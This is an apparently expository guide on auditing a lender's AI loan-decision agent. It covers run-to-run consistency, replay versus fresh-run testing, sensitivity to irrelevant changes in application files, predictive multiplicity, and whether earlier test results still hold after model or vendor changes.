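Suppose the agent takes ten steps, and at each step a second run has a 99% chance of matching the first if all earlier steps matched. The chance that the whole path repeats is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. At 95% per step it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so an agent that looks quite steady at each step would still take a different path on about four applications in ten.

Some steps vary more than others. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks, such as finding a free hour in a calendar and booking a meeting. When two runs differed, 60% of the first differences came in the first two steps. That share is less surprising given that even the hard tasks took only about three tool calls on average. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, studied agents that took about five steps to answer questions by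 searching documents. Runs of Llama 3.1 70B first diverged at step 2 on half of the questions, compared with 4% to 6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

An early difference between runs can affect every later step, since a different search at step 2 gives the model different documents for the rest of the run. Runs that differ early can also end up with the same information. If one run checks the employer before the bank statements and another checks the bank statements first, both have the same facts by the third step.

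*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) considers three reasons why repeat runs can be unreliable: randomness in the model and its environment, ambiguous instructions, and changes of plan. Ambiguity is the easiest for a lender to fix. In Yagubyan's tests, the consistency of the inputs agents gave their tools was 0.72 out of 1 on clear tasks, but 0.52 on four vague ones, such as "What should I focus on this week?" An agent told to "check the applicant's income" has more room to vary than one told to download three months of statements from every account.

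### Same decision, different path

What the auditor should compare depends on the claim.

| Claim | What has to match between runs |
|---|---|
| The applicant would get the same outcome again | The final decision |
| The lender carries out every required check | The required actions, and their order only where the policy sets one |
| The decision would rest on the same facts | The evidence: what the agent asked each tool and what came back |

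Khatchadourian measured all three levels in *DFAH-Bench*. The study used 100 synthetic cases. Half were alerts about suspicious transactions and half were errors in financial data, and the agent had to choose one of three outcomes for each. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 ran every case three times. These are the average shares of runs that matched the most common result for their case:

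| What had to match | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Names of the tools, in order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Names, inputs and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

The decision figures make the agents look more consistent than disagreement rates would, because a case where one run out of three differs still scores 67%. Terra's 95.1% means a 7–10% chance that two runs give different decisions, and Sonnet's 94.2% means a 9–12% chance. If the lender ran every application twice, even a 7% rate would give more than 4,000 applicants a year two different decisions.

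Even when all three decisions matched, the paths differed in about two thirds of cases. In one such case, Claude Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order each time and always escalated the case to a human. But one run searched the history of past fixes with a slightly different phrase and found nothing, while the other two found an entry about 50 earlier cases that had ended in escalation. An auditor who compared only decisions and tool names would have missed this difference. The strictest comparison, however, counts even a reworded message to the human as a different path, so the bottom row understates how often the runs agreed in substance.

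Yagubyan concluded that differences in tool inputs are harmless because they were not significantly related to whether the agent completed its task. That may be true of the wording of an email, but Khatchadourian's example shows that a different search phrase can change the evidence, even though it did not change the decision in that case.

*Replayable Financial Agents*, an earlier analysis by Khatchadourian, covers 2,957 runs of older models on the same two kinds of task. The widest gap between consistency of decisions and consistency of tool use came from Claude Sonnet 4 on the data errors. Its recorded decision was the same in all three runs on 84% of cases, but its sequence of tools was the same on only 26%. The 84% is doubtful because the software filled in a default outcome for unreadable answers. On this task the default was "quarantine", which was also the model's usual recorded decision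 on 49 of the 50 cases. The July 2026 runs had no such default.

The recorded actions in that analysis are more informative. For one faulty record with a negative price, all three runs ended in "quarantine", but only one called the tool that passes the case to a human. If the lender's agent alerted the fraud team in one run and not in another, the lender's control over fraud would differ even if the applicant's outcome were the same.

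When an agent's actions have effects of their own, the auditor should compare the actions themselves across runs. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) did this in *Same Patient, Different Order* for agents that order tests, medicines and referrals in a simulated hospital record system. They ran 50 tasks five times each on two small models at two temperatures. At a temperature of 0.7, Llama 3.1 8B placed orders in 43 tasks, and its orders differed between runs in all 43. In 26 of these tasks, it placed an order in some runs and none in others. Yet the benchmark failed all five runs in 22 of the 43 tasks, giving them the same verdict despite the different orders.

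Two runs of that model placed different orders 78% of the time on average. For the other model, Qwen3-4B, the figure was 8% at a temperature close to zero. Both models were much smaller than those a lender would probably use, and the researchers had compressed them further. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore claim only that a stable verdict can hide changing actions, and they do not estimate how common this is.

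### Replays and fresh runs

The auditor can repeat an agent's work by replaying it or by running it afresh. A replay reruns the agent's program but supplies the stored response whenever the program calls the model or a tool. A fresh run calls the model again.

*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes software designed for replays. It stores every model response under a code computed from the whole request. During a replay, an identical request retrieves the stored response, so the model never runs. In strict mode, the software compares each event with the original record and stops at the first difference. A replay that reaches the end shows that the record contains everything needed to reconstruct the run and that the lender's own code around the model still behaves as it did originally.

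A replay does not show what the model would decide next time. Nakajima describes the determinism of a replay as "never a claim that running the agent is reproducible". A lender could truthfully report that 1,000 out of 1,000 replays gave the original outcome even if chance had decided half of the applications. The documentation of another recording tool, *NovaFabric* (2026), makes the same distinction by calling the re-run of a prompt a month later "a new experiment".

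Replays are still worth doing because many records would fail them. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) tested 44 records from agents that develop trading strategies. All 44 decisions could be replayed when the records grouped the files by stage and linked them to each other, but none could be replayed when the same files were in no particular order.

A replay can also miss actions that the recording software never captured, and comparing records will not reveal this if they all omit the same thing. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian deleted the first tool call, or every tool call, from the records of 48 runs. The records still agreed perfectly, but a second log, written by the part of the software that carried out the calls, revealed every deletion. The lender's auditor could use the credit bureau's list of enquiries in the same way, because the lender does not write it.

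For a fresh run, the auditor has to choose between frozen data and live systems.

| Method | What a match shows | What a mismatch may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of stored responses | The record is complete enough to reconstruct the run | Something is missing from the record, or the lender's program has changed |
| Fresh run on frozen data | The agent decided the same way on the same facts | The agent varies |
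| Fresh run on live systems | The agent and its tools together gave the same outcome | The agent varies, or the facts or tools have changed |

Frozen data is harder to arrange for an agent than for a single model call. The agent may send a query in November that it did not send in March, as with the reworded search phrase, and no stored response will exist for it. A copy of the databases from the day of the application solves this better than a list of stored responses, but the lender has to keep such copies.

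Live systems avoid that problem but introduce changes unrelated to the agent. In an experiment by Han, a routine update to a credit-scoring model moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to cross the lending threshold, so the updated model could no longer reproduce the earlier denial. An agent that used this model as a tool would change its decision even if the agent itself were perfectly consistent.

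Live runs can also cause harm. Running an application again might send the employer a second letter, add another enquiry to the applicant's credit file or pay out a loan twice. The auditor therefore needs a test version of any system the agent can change, and it must accept and reject the same requests as the real system. The benchmark that Bellibatlu and colleagues used reported success for any order in a readable format. When they sent one order to the two addresses that agents had been using, the actual record server accepted it at one and rejected it at the other. An agent that receives a false confirmation has no reason to try again, so it may behave differently in the test than in real use.

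### Fixing the steps in advance

If letting an agent choose its steps causes variation, the lender could fix the steps in advance. *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (Dhage, 2026) tested this on two tasks, calculating expected losses on a portfolio of 12 loans and classifying the ten clauses of a contract. The constrained design fixed four steps, allowed one tool at each, checked the results and retried after a failure. Two open models did each task 100 times under each design. The table gives the share of runs whose complete record matched the most common one.

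| Task and model | No constraints | Fixed steps | Fixed steps and plan format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan losses, Qwen-2.5-7B | 91% | 93% | 98% |
| Contract clauses, Qwen-2.5-7B | 79% | 68% | 100% |
| Loan losses, Gemma-3-27B | 42% | 55% | 100% |
| Contract clauses, Gemma-3-27B | 56% | 38% | 100% |

Fixing the steps appeared to make two of the four combinations worse. Dhage traced this to the plan the model wrote before it began. The comparison treated "load_document" and "Load Document" as different, although the tools, steps and results were already nearly the same across all successful runs. In the last column, the model had to write its plan in a set format, and the software logged a standard version of it. Most of the rise to 100% therefore comes from better measurement, so it is weak evidence that the constraints made the agents' decisions more consistent. The paper's abstract gives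 100% for all four combinations, but its results show 98% for one, because the model failed to call a tool in two runs.

The tasks also had known answers, and all the runs used one portfolio and one contract. A lender would learn little from these runs about applications that require judgement. With all the constraints, Gemma took 41% to 47% longer than with none, while Qwen took 14% to 25% less time.

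*DFAH-Bench* includes a separate test that gives somewhat better evidence that fixed steps make decisions more consistent. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 each compared pairs of financial records in 50 cases, eight times per case, and every case required the same four tools. The records were usable for 99 of the 100 combinations of model and case, and in all 99 the decisions, texts and paths repeated exactly. However, the models ran locally, so the absence of other customers' traffic may also have contributed.

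Fixing the steps helps the lender regardless of these results. If ordinary software orders the credit check and downloads the statements, the auditor can test those steps like any other automated control. Only the language model's reading of the documents and its decision can then vary.

### Whether agreement means the agent is right

Agents that take similar steps each time they answer a question are right more often, but much of this is because those questions tend to be easier. Mehta ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions. When the ten runs followed at most two different paths, the most common answer was correct 82% to 87% of the time, depending on the model. When they followed four or more, it was correct 41% to 65% of the time. Hard questions cause both variation and mistakes. After Mehta allowed for difficulty, the link between consistency and accuracy weakened for three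 models and disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Yagubyan found a similar gap. Agents were correct in 90.2% of runs when they used similar sequences of tools from run to run, and in 61.2% when they did not. Part of this gap comes from the scoring. A run counted as correct only if the agent had used every required tool, so skipping one lowered both the similarity and the score.

Auditors cannot detect errors that an agent makes every time by comparing repeat runs. In Mehta's study, between 5.5% and 10% of the questions had consistent paths but a most common answer that was wrong. These questions accounted for 61% of the errors made by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most consistent model, and 25% of those made by Llama, the least consistent. So repeat runs may expose a smaller share of an agent's errors as it becomes more consistent.

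Repeated failure also occurs in programming. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, gave agents 50 software bugs to fix, with five attempts at each. For 19 of the bugs, GPT-5 submitted a fix every time and none of the five passed the tests. Failed fixes for the same bug were much more alike than fixes for different bugs, but this shows little, because any two attempts at one bug are likely to edit the same code. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) made a more useful comparison, between pairs of runs on the same customer-service tasks. Pairs of successful runs scored 0.95 for similarity and pairs of failed runs 0.40, so failures were less alike than successes but still far from random.

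A model can be consistent and still often wrong, as *DFAH-Bench* shows in a test of models that approve or block a banking agent's next action. Khatchadourian wrote 108 situations, each with a correct verdict under explicit rules, and submitted each one three times. The decision model Jev gave its usual verdict 98.7% of the time, compared with 93.1% for DeepSeek v4.1 Flash. But Jev's verdicts matched the rules in only 54.5% of requests, compared with 82.6% for DeepSeek. An auditor who measured only repetition would therefore have preferred the less accurate model. Jev was wrong all three times in 46 situations, and DeepSeek in 9. Jev often approved an action when a necessary fact was missing, such as today's date for an offer that expires. Some of the repeated verdicts may have been stored answers rather than new decisions.

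*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest study so far. It tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 tasks that involved research and files and 26 in airline customer service. Each model did every task five times, at temperature 0 where the provider allowed it. The study measures outcome consistency as (2p − 1)², averaged over the tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed at a task. This equals one minus twice the chance that one of two runs succeeds and the other fails, so a score of 0.8 means that chance is 10%.

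Scores were low for all the models, and overall reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months, even though accuracy rose a lot. The agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied the order. An agent that fails every time gets a perfect score on this measure, so the auditor also needs the success rate.

A success rate also doesn't show whether failures, like changed decisions, are concentrated in a few cases or spread over all of them. Auditors cannot simply calculate the chance that several runs all succeed from the success rate, because that assumes the runs are independent, and *ReliabilityBench* (2026) warns that they often are not. Failures were concentrated in Mehta's programming results, where for most bugs either all five fixes passed or none did.

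A lender might run its agent three times on every application and use any disagreement between the runs. In Mehta's question-answering study, taking the majority answer raised accuracy by 2 points at most. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy to 87% or 88% for three of the four models, but left 38% to 46% of the questions unanswered. A lender would refer such cases to an underwriter.

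These two rules affect consistency differently. If a single run approves an application 90% of the time and otherwise refers it, two single runs disagree 18% of the time. If the lender takes the majority of three runs, two such decisions disagree only 5% of the time. If it approves only when all three runs do, it approves 73% of the time, and two such decisions disagree 40% of the time. Requiring all three runs to approve, the rule that improved accuracy more, would therefore make this application's outcome less consistent. The auditor should test the rule the lender actually uses and count each set of three runs as one decision.

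### A test plan for the lender's agent

If the agent gathers the documents itself, the auditor could proceed as follows:

1. List the checks that the credit policy requires for every application, such as a credit check and three months of bank statements, and note where their order matters. The agent may vary everything else.
2. Replay 50 of the year's runs from the stored records, and compare the logged credit checks with the bureau's own list.
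3. Set up a test copy of the lender's systems with the data from each application's date.
4. Draw 300 applications at random and run the agent twice on each, resetting the copy between runs.
5. For each pair, compare the outcome, the required checks and the main facts that the agent found, such as income, debts and missed payments.
6. For 100 new applications, start a second run on the live systems the same day, with payments and messages switched off and the first run's credit report supplied again.
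7. Ask an underwriter to judge a random sample of the pairs that agreed, because both runs may have made the same mistake.

Suppose the outcomes differ in 6 of the 300 pairs. In another 9 pairs, both runs approve the applicant, but one of them skips the credit check. The auditor compares only the 6 disagreements, or 2% of pairs, with the tolerance for inconsistent decisions. The 9 skipped checks are evidence against a different claim, that the lender checks everyone's credit before lending. They occur in 1.5% of the 600 runs, which is equivalent to about 900 applications a year. The auditor would have missed these skipped checks by comparing only outcomes.

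## Testing whether similar cases get similar decisions

Every test so far involves submitting the same application twice, but no two applicants send identical files. One puts the payslip before the bank statement, another includes a long letter from an employer, and a third scans the pages slightly crooked.

In *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data*, Zhang, Ye and Zha (2026) tested GPT-6 Luna Decisions, a decision model built on GPT-6 Luna. It gave the same answer whenever they repeated a request exactly, so an auditor who only repeated requests would have found no disagreement. But when they listed the permitted answers in reverse order, 23% of its classifications changed, nearly always to the answer that now came first.

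### A formal condition

Treating like cases alike is an old idea of justice, which *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) links to Aristotle. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turned it into a mathematical condition:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here x and y are two applicants, and d(x, y) measures how much they differ in ways that matter for the decision, from 0 for no relevant difference up to 1. M(x) is the set of probabilities with which the system gives applicant x each outcome. D is the distance between two such sets, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities for each outcome. If one applicant has a 90% chance of "approve" and a 10% chance of "refer", and another has 80% and 20%, D is (0.1 + 0.1)/2, or 0.1. The condition then holds only if d(x, y) is at least 0.1.

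This condition limits how differently a system may treat similar people, but does not require the system to tell good applicants from bad ones. A lender that approved everyone would meet it, and so would one that tossed a coin for each applicant.

The condition also rules out sharp cut-offs. Suppose a lender approves everyone who earns at least 2,500 a month and declines everyone else. Applicants who earn 2,499 and 2,500 are almost identical but get opposite outcomes, so D (the distance between outcomes) is 1 while d (the distance between applicants) is close to 0. To meet the condition, the lender would have to raise the chance of approval gradually, say from 0% at 2,000 to 100% at 3,000. An applicant who earns 2,500 would then be approved in half of all runs, and the lender would fail any test of whether repeated runs give the same decision.

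Auditors can avoid this conflict by testing only changes that the policy treats as irrelevant. d is 0 for these changes, so both versions of a file must have the same chance of each outcome. A system with a sharp cut-off can pass that test.

### Which differences count

Dwork and colleagues call access to the measure d "one of the most challenging aspects" of their framework. They want it to be public and open to debate, and expect a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) describes an alternative that relies on a human arbiter. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) points out that a realistic measure is often not a simple function of the facts a system has about each person. For example, two loan applicants may both show six months without income, one because of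 parental leave and the other because of a dismissal, and the lender's data may not include the reasons.

A list of irrelevant changes is easier to write than a full measure of similarity, but it still requires judgement. Few people would object to including the applicant's name or the order of the documents. Spelling mistakes in an employer's letter are harder to classify, because they may be a sign of forgery. Layout should not matter unless a poor scan makes a figure unreadable, which changes the evidence. The auditor should agree the list with whoever is responsible for the credit policy before the test, because afterwards the lender would have a motive to call any embarrassing difference relevant.

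### Changing what should not matter

The auditor takes a real application, changes one irrelevant detail, submits both versions and compares the decisions. Some decisions would change even without the edit, so the auditor also needs repeat runs of the same version for comparison. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) handled this by sending each item to a model four times, twice in each of two wordings.

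Repeating only the original version can mislead the auditor. Suppose the model approves the original in 70% of runs and the edited version in 90%. Two runs of the original disagree 42% of the time, while a run of each version disagree 34% of the time. The edit seems to have made the decisions more consistent, although it raised the applicant's chance of approval by 20 points. The auditor can correct this by repeating the edited version as well. Two runs of the edited version disagree 18% of the time, so the average for the two versions is 30%, and the edit accounts for the 4-point difference between that average and 34%.

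With "refer" and "decline" again counted together, this calculation always gives the square of the change in the chance of approval:

disagreement between versions − average disagreement within versions = (p − q)²

Here p and q are the two chances of approval. When there are only two outcomes, the gap between p and q is also the distance D in Dwork and colleagues' condition, so the test directly measures how far the model violates that condition.

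The lender's results for 1,000 applications might look like this:

| What the auditor changed | Same version run twice | Original against edited | Caused by the edit | Applicants a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the documents | 1.7% | 4.1% | 2.4% | 1,440 |
| Bank statement as a scanned letter instead of a table | 2.1% | 6.8% | 4.7% | 2,820 |
| Wording of the employer's letter | 1.7% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 720 |
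| Applicant's name | 1.7% | 1.8% | 0.1% | 60 |

Without the repeat runs, the auditor might have attributed all of the 1.8%, or about 1,080 applicants, to the name. But the margin of error is around one percentage point, so the name could still affect decisions for several hundred people. The auditor should also check the direction of the changes. If scanned statements mostly turn approvals into referrals, the lender is putting the customers of certain banks at a disadvantage. If the changes go equally in both directions, the approval rate stays the same, but individual outcomes still depend on layout.

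Auditors need to check their edits, because an edit can easily change more than they intended. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that they could recover the original request from each rewritten one. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) used rewritten policies and had three people check each pair for differences in meaning, such as in a rule's scope or exceptions.

The auditor should also make changes that ought to affect the decision, such as adding a missed payment, because a model that ignores the file would pass every test that uses only irrelevant changes. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026), a hiring study, removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's CV. The average score from one model, MiniMax-M3, fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted the candidate every time.

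If the lender's model returned a score, the auditor could use a method from *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (Kunievsky and Evans, 2025). It splits the variation in a model's answers into the share due to what people ask for, the share due to how they word it, and the share that remains when the wording is fixed. For the lender, the first share would correspond to real differences between applicants.

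### How much layout, wording and order matter

Zhang and colleagues found that the format of a record affected every model they tested. They had four decision models and three language models classify records from ten datasets, and rewrote each record as a list, as sentences or in other standard formats. Each change of format altered 12% to 21% of the classifications. For the open models, that was about ten times as many as changed when the same request was sent again. Roughly a third or more of the classifications changed under at least one change of format. Accuracy changed much less, because the altered classifications were mostly of borderline records, which the models got right about as often as wrong.

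The decision models' probabilities identified these records well. Among the quarter of decisions with the highest probability, at most 5% changed under any rewrite of the table, with one exception at 15.5%. A lender could therefore send low-probability cases to an underwriter. This would miss decisions that are stable but wrong, which made up 17% to 23% of the decision models' classifications and anomaly checks.

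Larger figures come from hiring. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested 102 fictional candidates for 17 occupations, presenting each in five ways, including as plain paragraphs and in text polished by AI. A model scored every CV separately, and the study compared the scores of pairs of candidates for the same job. Changing the presentation altered between 28.5% and 45.6% of these comparisons. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and a change from a tie to a one-point lead counted as a different result. The study also did not repeat runs on identical CVs, so any variation between such runs could not be subtracted. It is good evidence that small models react to presentation, but a poor guide to how often a lender's approvals would change.

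The wording of the lender's credit policy can matter too. Weng and colleagues studied models that compare a record of an AI agent's actions with a written safety policy and return "safe" or "unsafe". Rewording the policy without changing its meaning changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, on top of those that would have changed in repeat runs. For three of the four small models, the most disruptive rewrite was moving the exceptions to the front. Making the policy more lenient changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost all in the expected direction, so the models were using the policy. Rewording alone caused no extra changes in a larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

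Bellibatlu and colleagues tested 25 models on 880 items and found that rewording the instructions affected some types of answer much more than others. It reduced agreement by 5.7 percentage points when the models judged whether a statement was true, but by 18.1 points when they rated a summary from 1 to 5. The lender's three outcomes leave less room for small shifts than a five-point scale. Medical decisions were also fairly stable in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), where rewording the cases changed fewer than 9% of three leading models' decisions on average, and simply repeating them changed 3%.

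In the newest tests, changing the name on a file has had little average effect on decisions. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models 40,726 requests about job applications, loans and emergency patients. The main comparisons used identical files under names that suggested different races and genders. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, none of the 36 differences they had planned to test was statistically significant. Being listed first among four candidates had an effect at least as large as any they measured for race or gender, though the effects were too close in size to separate reliably. Arcuschin and colleagues found small differences by gender in loan decisions, but they used other models, and their much larger number of base applications made small effects easier to detect.

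An average effect of zero can also hide changes in individual scores. Roy and colleagues found no overall effect of Indian surnames associated with disadvantaged castes and tribes. But one model scored the same CV at 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and at 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. The researchers chose such examples afterwards from many comparisons, so some may be ordinary variation between runs. An auditor who found a gap like this should run both versions again.

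Roy and colleagues also asked models to choose between two CVs. All four models picked the stronger candidate more often when that CV came second, and two picked it less than half the time when it came first. In *Beyond the Name* (2026), models that had to pick one of two CVs overwhelmingly picked the first. When the researchers allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie in at least 94% of pairs. These effects would not affect the lender's applicants, because the model decides each application separately. But an auditor who tested for bias by showing the model two applicants at once could easily mistake these effects for discrimination.

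Legal questions have produced both the worst and the best results. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models whether an insurance policy covered a loss, using 138 scenarios and nine versions of the question. Of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, only 9 produced the same answer under all nine versions. The models were old, and many had no training beyond predicting text. Some versions of the question, such as whether one disagrees that John is not covered, would also confuse people. Without the four most troublesome versions, a third of the combinations were consistent.

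In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 a case that 61 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. A passenger had been injured in a car crash, and the question was whether to apply the law of Kansas, which caps damages, or of Nebraska, which does not. The experiment varied where the crash happened, which state's court heard the case, and whether the driver or the passenger was the more sympathetic person. GPT-5 chose the legally correct state's law every time, whereas the judges did so 52% of the time. Sympathy swayed neither the model nor the judges, although in a companion study, *Judge AI* (2026), it did influence human judges but not the models.

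The two legal results differ partly because GPT-5 is much newer and partly because the crash case was designed to have a correct answer. Disputed cases are harder, and *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) found that leading models of the time sometimes changed which side they favored when asked the same hard question from a real case. The lender's auditor should therefore include applications with conflicting documents, since clear ones would probably pass the consistency test.

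### Equally accurate models that disagree

Auditors can find another kind of inconsistency by keeping the application the same and changing the model. Suppose the lender replaces its language model with a scorecard derived from past loans. If it had left out a random tenth of those loans, it could have obtained a slightly different scorecard with the same accuracy. Some applicants would pass under one scorecard and fail under the other.

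Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, named this predictive multiplicity. If R is a model's error rate, f* the most accurate model and ε a small margin, a problem has predictive multiplicity when there is another model f such that:

R(f) − R(f*) ≤ ε, and f(x) ≠ f*(x) for at least one person x

Two proposed measures describe how much decisions depend on the choice of model. Discrepancy is the largest share of decisions that could change if a lender switched to a single rival model. Ambiguity is the share of people who would get a different decision from at least one rival. On data about US criminal defendants, a rival with 1% less accuracy could disagree on more than 17% of predictions, and 44% of predictions depended on the choice of model, according to the summary in *Collaborative Filtering under Model Uncertainty* (2020). When the task was to predict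 violent crime, 72.9% of African-American defendants and 37.2% of white defendants had conflicting predictions.

These figures describe the worst case, because the researchers searched for the rivals that disagreed most. Two scorecards that each make 6,000 wrong decisions a year would never disagree if they were wrong about the same 6,000 people, but would disagree about 12,000 people if their errors didn't overlap. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) argues that the overlap in errors matters more than the number of rival models, and that the problem may be far less severe than in the worst case.

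In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023), Cooper and colleagues instead measured typical disagreement between models. They trained many models on random samples of the same data and calculated how often two of them agree about a given person, which they call self-consistency. This is like the agreement rate for repeat runs, except that each run uses a newly trained model. If 52 of 100 models approve an applicant and 48 decline, two of them agree about half the time. Cooper's thesis, *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), calls such decisions "effectively arbitrary" and proposes a system that combines many models and gives no answer when they disagree too much.

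Later work supports that remedy. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) trained 1,500 medical models and found that combining them and withholding uncertain answers reduced conflicting predictions and improved accuracy. Larger, more accurate models also conflicted less. The unequal burden across groups has been less consistent between studies. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), which predicted rearrest, ambiguity was 39% for African-Americans, 49% for white defendants and 98% for Hispanic defendants. A lender would have to measure how the burden differs across groups of its own applicants.

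*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) argues that the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to give information about how well those systems perform for specific individuals, and that measuring predictive multiplicity is a suitable way to do this.

The lender can't retrain a hosted language model, but it chose one model from several and one wording of the model's instructions from many. The auditor could run 300 applications through two models that did equally well in the lender's trials, or through five equivalent versions of the instructions, and count the applicants who get different decisions.

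### A frozen model and the person it declines

Suppose the lender trains 100 equally accurate scorecards, picks one at random and never changes it. Of the 100, 52 would approve a particular applicant, but the chosen one rejects her. It will reject her every time she applies with the same file, so the auditor will see the same decision every time. Her rejection still depended on a random choice, which the lender made before she applied. The same objection applies to fixing the seed of a language model.

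A defender of the lender could reply that any single rule has to draw a line somewhere. A policy that caps debt payments at 40% of income could reasonably have used 39% or 41%, and applicants at 40.5% lose out because the lender chose a round number. People accept such lines in tax and voting law. Making a new random draw for each applicant would hardly be fairer. The results on layout partly support this reply, since most of the changed decisions were borderline.

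The reply works best for a rule that people can read. An applicant at 40.5% can learn the limit, pay off a small debt and apply again, and everyone on the other side of the limit has a lower ratio. The applicant with the unlucky scorecard may not be near any limit the lender could tell her about. The reply fails altogether for irrelevant changes, because two versions of the same person's file then get different decisions, and no credit policy justifies the difference.

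The lender can already refer applications to underwriters, and it could do so when reasonable models disagree. If it ran every application through five equally good versions of its system and referred those without a unanimous result, far fewer applicants would get an automatic decision that depended on the choice of version. If the versions disagreed on 5% of applications, underwriters would have 3,000 more files a year. The auditor would then also need to test the underwriters' consistency, since the federal judges' 52% is a reason not to assume it.

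## Extending a test result over the whole audit period

Suppose the lender's auditor re-ran 300 applications in March and was satisfied with the result. That result covers October only if the system did not change in between. For conventional software, auditors deal with this by benchmarking, which means verifying that the program has not changed and then relying on the earlier test. Paragraphs .B30 to .B33 of the PCAOB standard AS 2201 list factors for deciding when that is reasonable. These factors lead to different answers for a frozen model on the lender's own servers and for one hosted by a vendor.

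### The benchmarking factors, one by one

An automated control may depend on files, tables, data and parameters. Paragraph .B30 gives the example of a rate table used to calculate interest. The language model depends on its instructions, the credit policy, the index that the search program uses to pick passages, and the sampling settings. A lender that hosts its own model can compute a hash of each file and compare the hashes from March and October. A hash is a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. A lender that uses a vendor's model can do this for its own instructions and documents, but not for the vendor's safety filters or the instructions the vendor adds.

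Benchmarking also suits a control that the auditor can match to a defined program. The self-hosted model meets this condition easily because the lender can hash both the model and the serving software. A vendor's customer has only the model's name to go by. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered dated or versioned names, but none published information that would let an outsider verify which model was answering. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. The hosting company Replicate makes better matching possible because it identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents.

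Stability, meaning few changes from one period to the next, also matters. The lender can leave its own model unchanged for a year, but a vendor may retire a hosted model. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested four hosted models in September 2025 and could access only one of them in the same way a year later. Vendors' stated notice periods for retiring a model ranged from none to six months, and no contract guaranteed a stable model. OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice for one of the four models, although their stated period was six.

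The surviving model was a date-stamped version of GPT-4.1. In each year, Facchini asked it 5,400 times whether to invest in a startup and how much, varying only the founder's name and university. The extra amount for founders from elite universities fell from about €17,000 to €13,000. Taken together, the nine effects changed by more than chance would explain (p = 0.005), though no single effect did under the strictest test. In both years, the model's answer was to invest every time. If a lender's model followed the same pattern, its loan amounts would change while its approvals stayed the same.

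The auditor also needs reliable evidence of when programs changed. AS 2201 suggests using a report of when the company compiled its programs. For a self-hosted model, a deployment log and the hashes serve the same purpose. The nearest equivalent at OpenAI is the fingerprint that comes with some answers. For *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) sent the same request to six model names over two months and collected 69,600 fingerprints. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different fingerprints, and the dated version of GPT-4.1 returned 163. Most of these differences may not have affected a decision, but an auditor could not tell which ones did.

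According to paragraph .B32, benchmarking is especially effective for purchased software that is very unlikely to change, for example because the vendor does not let customers modify the source code. This example makes sense for software on the customer's own computers, where it stays as installed. Customers can't modify a hosted model either, but the vendor can change it at any time without involving them.

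Even a frozen model eventually needs a new baseline. Under paragraph .B33, the timing depends on the strength of the IT controls, the nature of any changes, other related tests, the consequences of errors, and whether the business has changed. The standard gives the example of a control designed for positive amounts, which fails when negative amounts appear. Similarly, if the lender starts accepting couriers who earn a fee per delivery, a March test on salaried applicants provides little evidence of how the model treats them, even though every hash still matches.

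| Part of the lender's system | Can the auditor rely on the March test in October? |
|---|---|
| Interest calculation | Yes, by ordinary benchmarking |
| Frozen self-hosted model with deterministic serving | Yes, if the hashes match and the applicants are similar |
| The same model with ordinary serving | Yes, for the disagreement rate, if server traffic is also similar |
| Vendor's model under a fixed version name | Not without new tests |
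| Vendor's model under a name that can move to a newer version | Not without new tests, and the lender should first switch to a fixed version if there is one |

For the self-hosted model, the baseline has to be the whole sample of 300 applications, not one correct decision.

### Changes that ordinary change control misses

Ordinary change control covers program code. A developer proposes a change, a colleague approves it, and the system logs both steps. Much of what determines a language model's decisions is not code, so people can change it without going through this process.

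| What changes | How it can escape | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | A credit manager edits the text in a web form | A hash of the instructions in every decision record |
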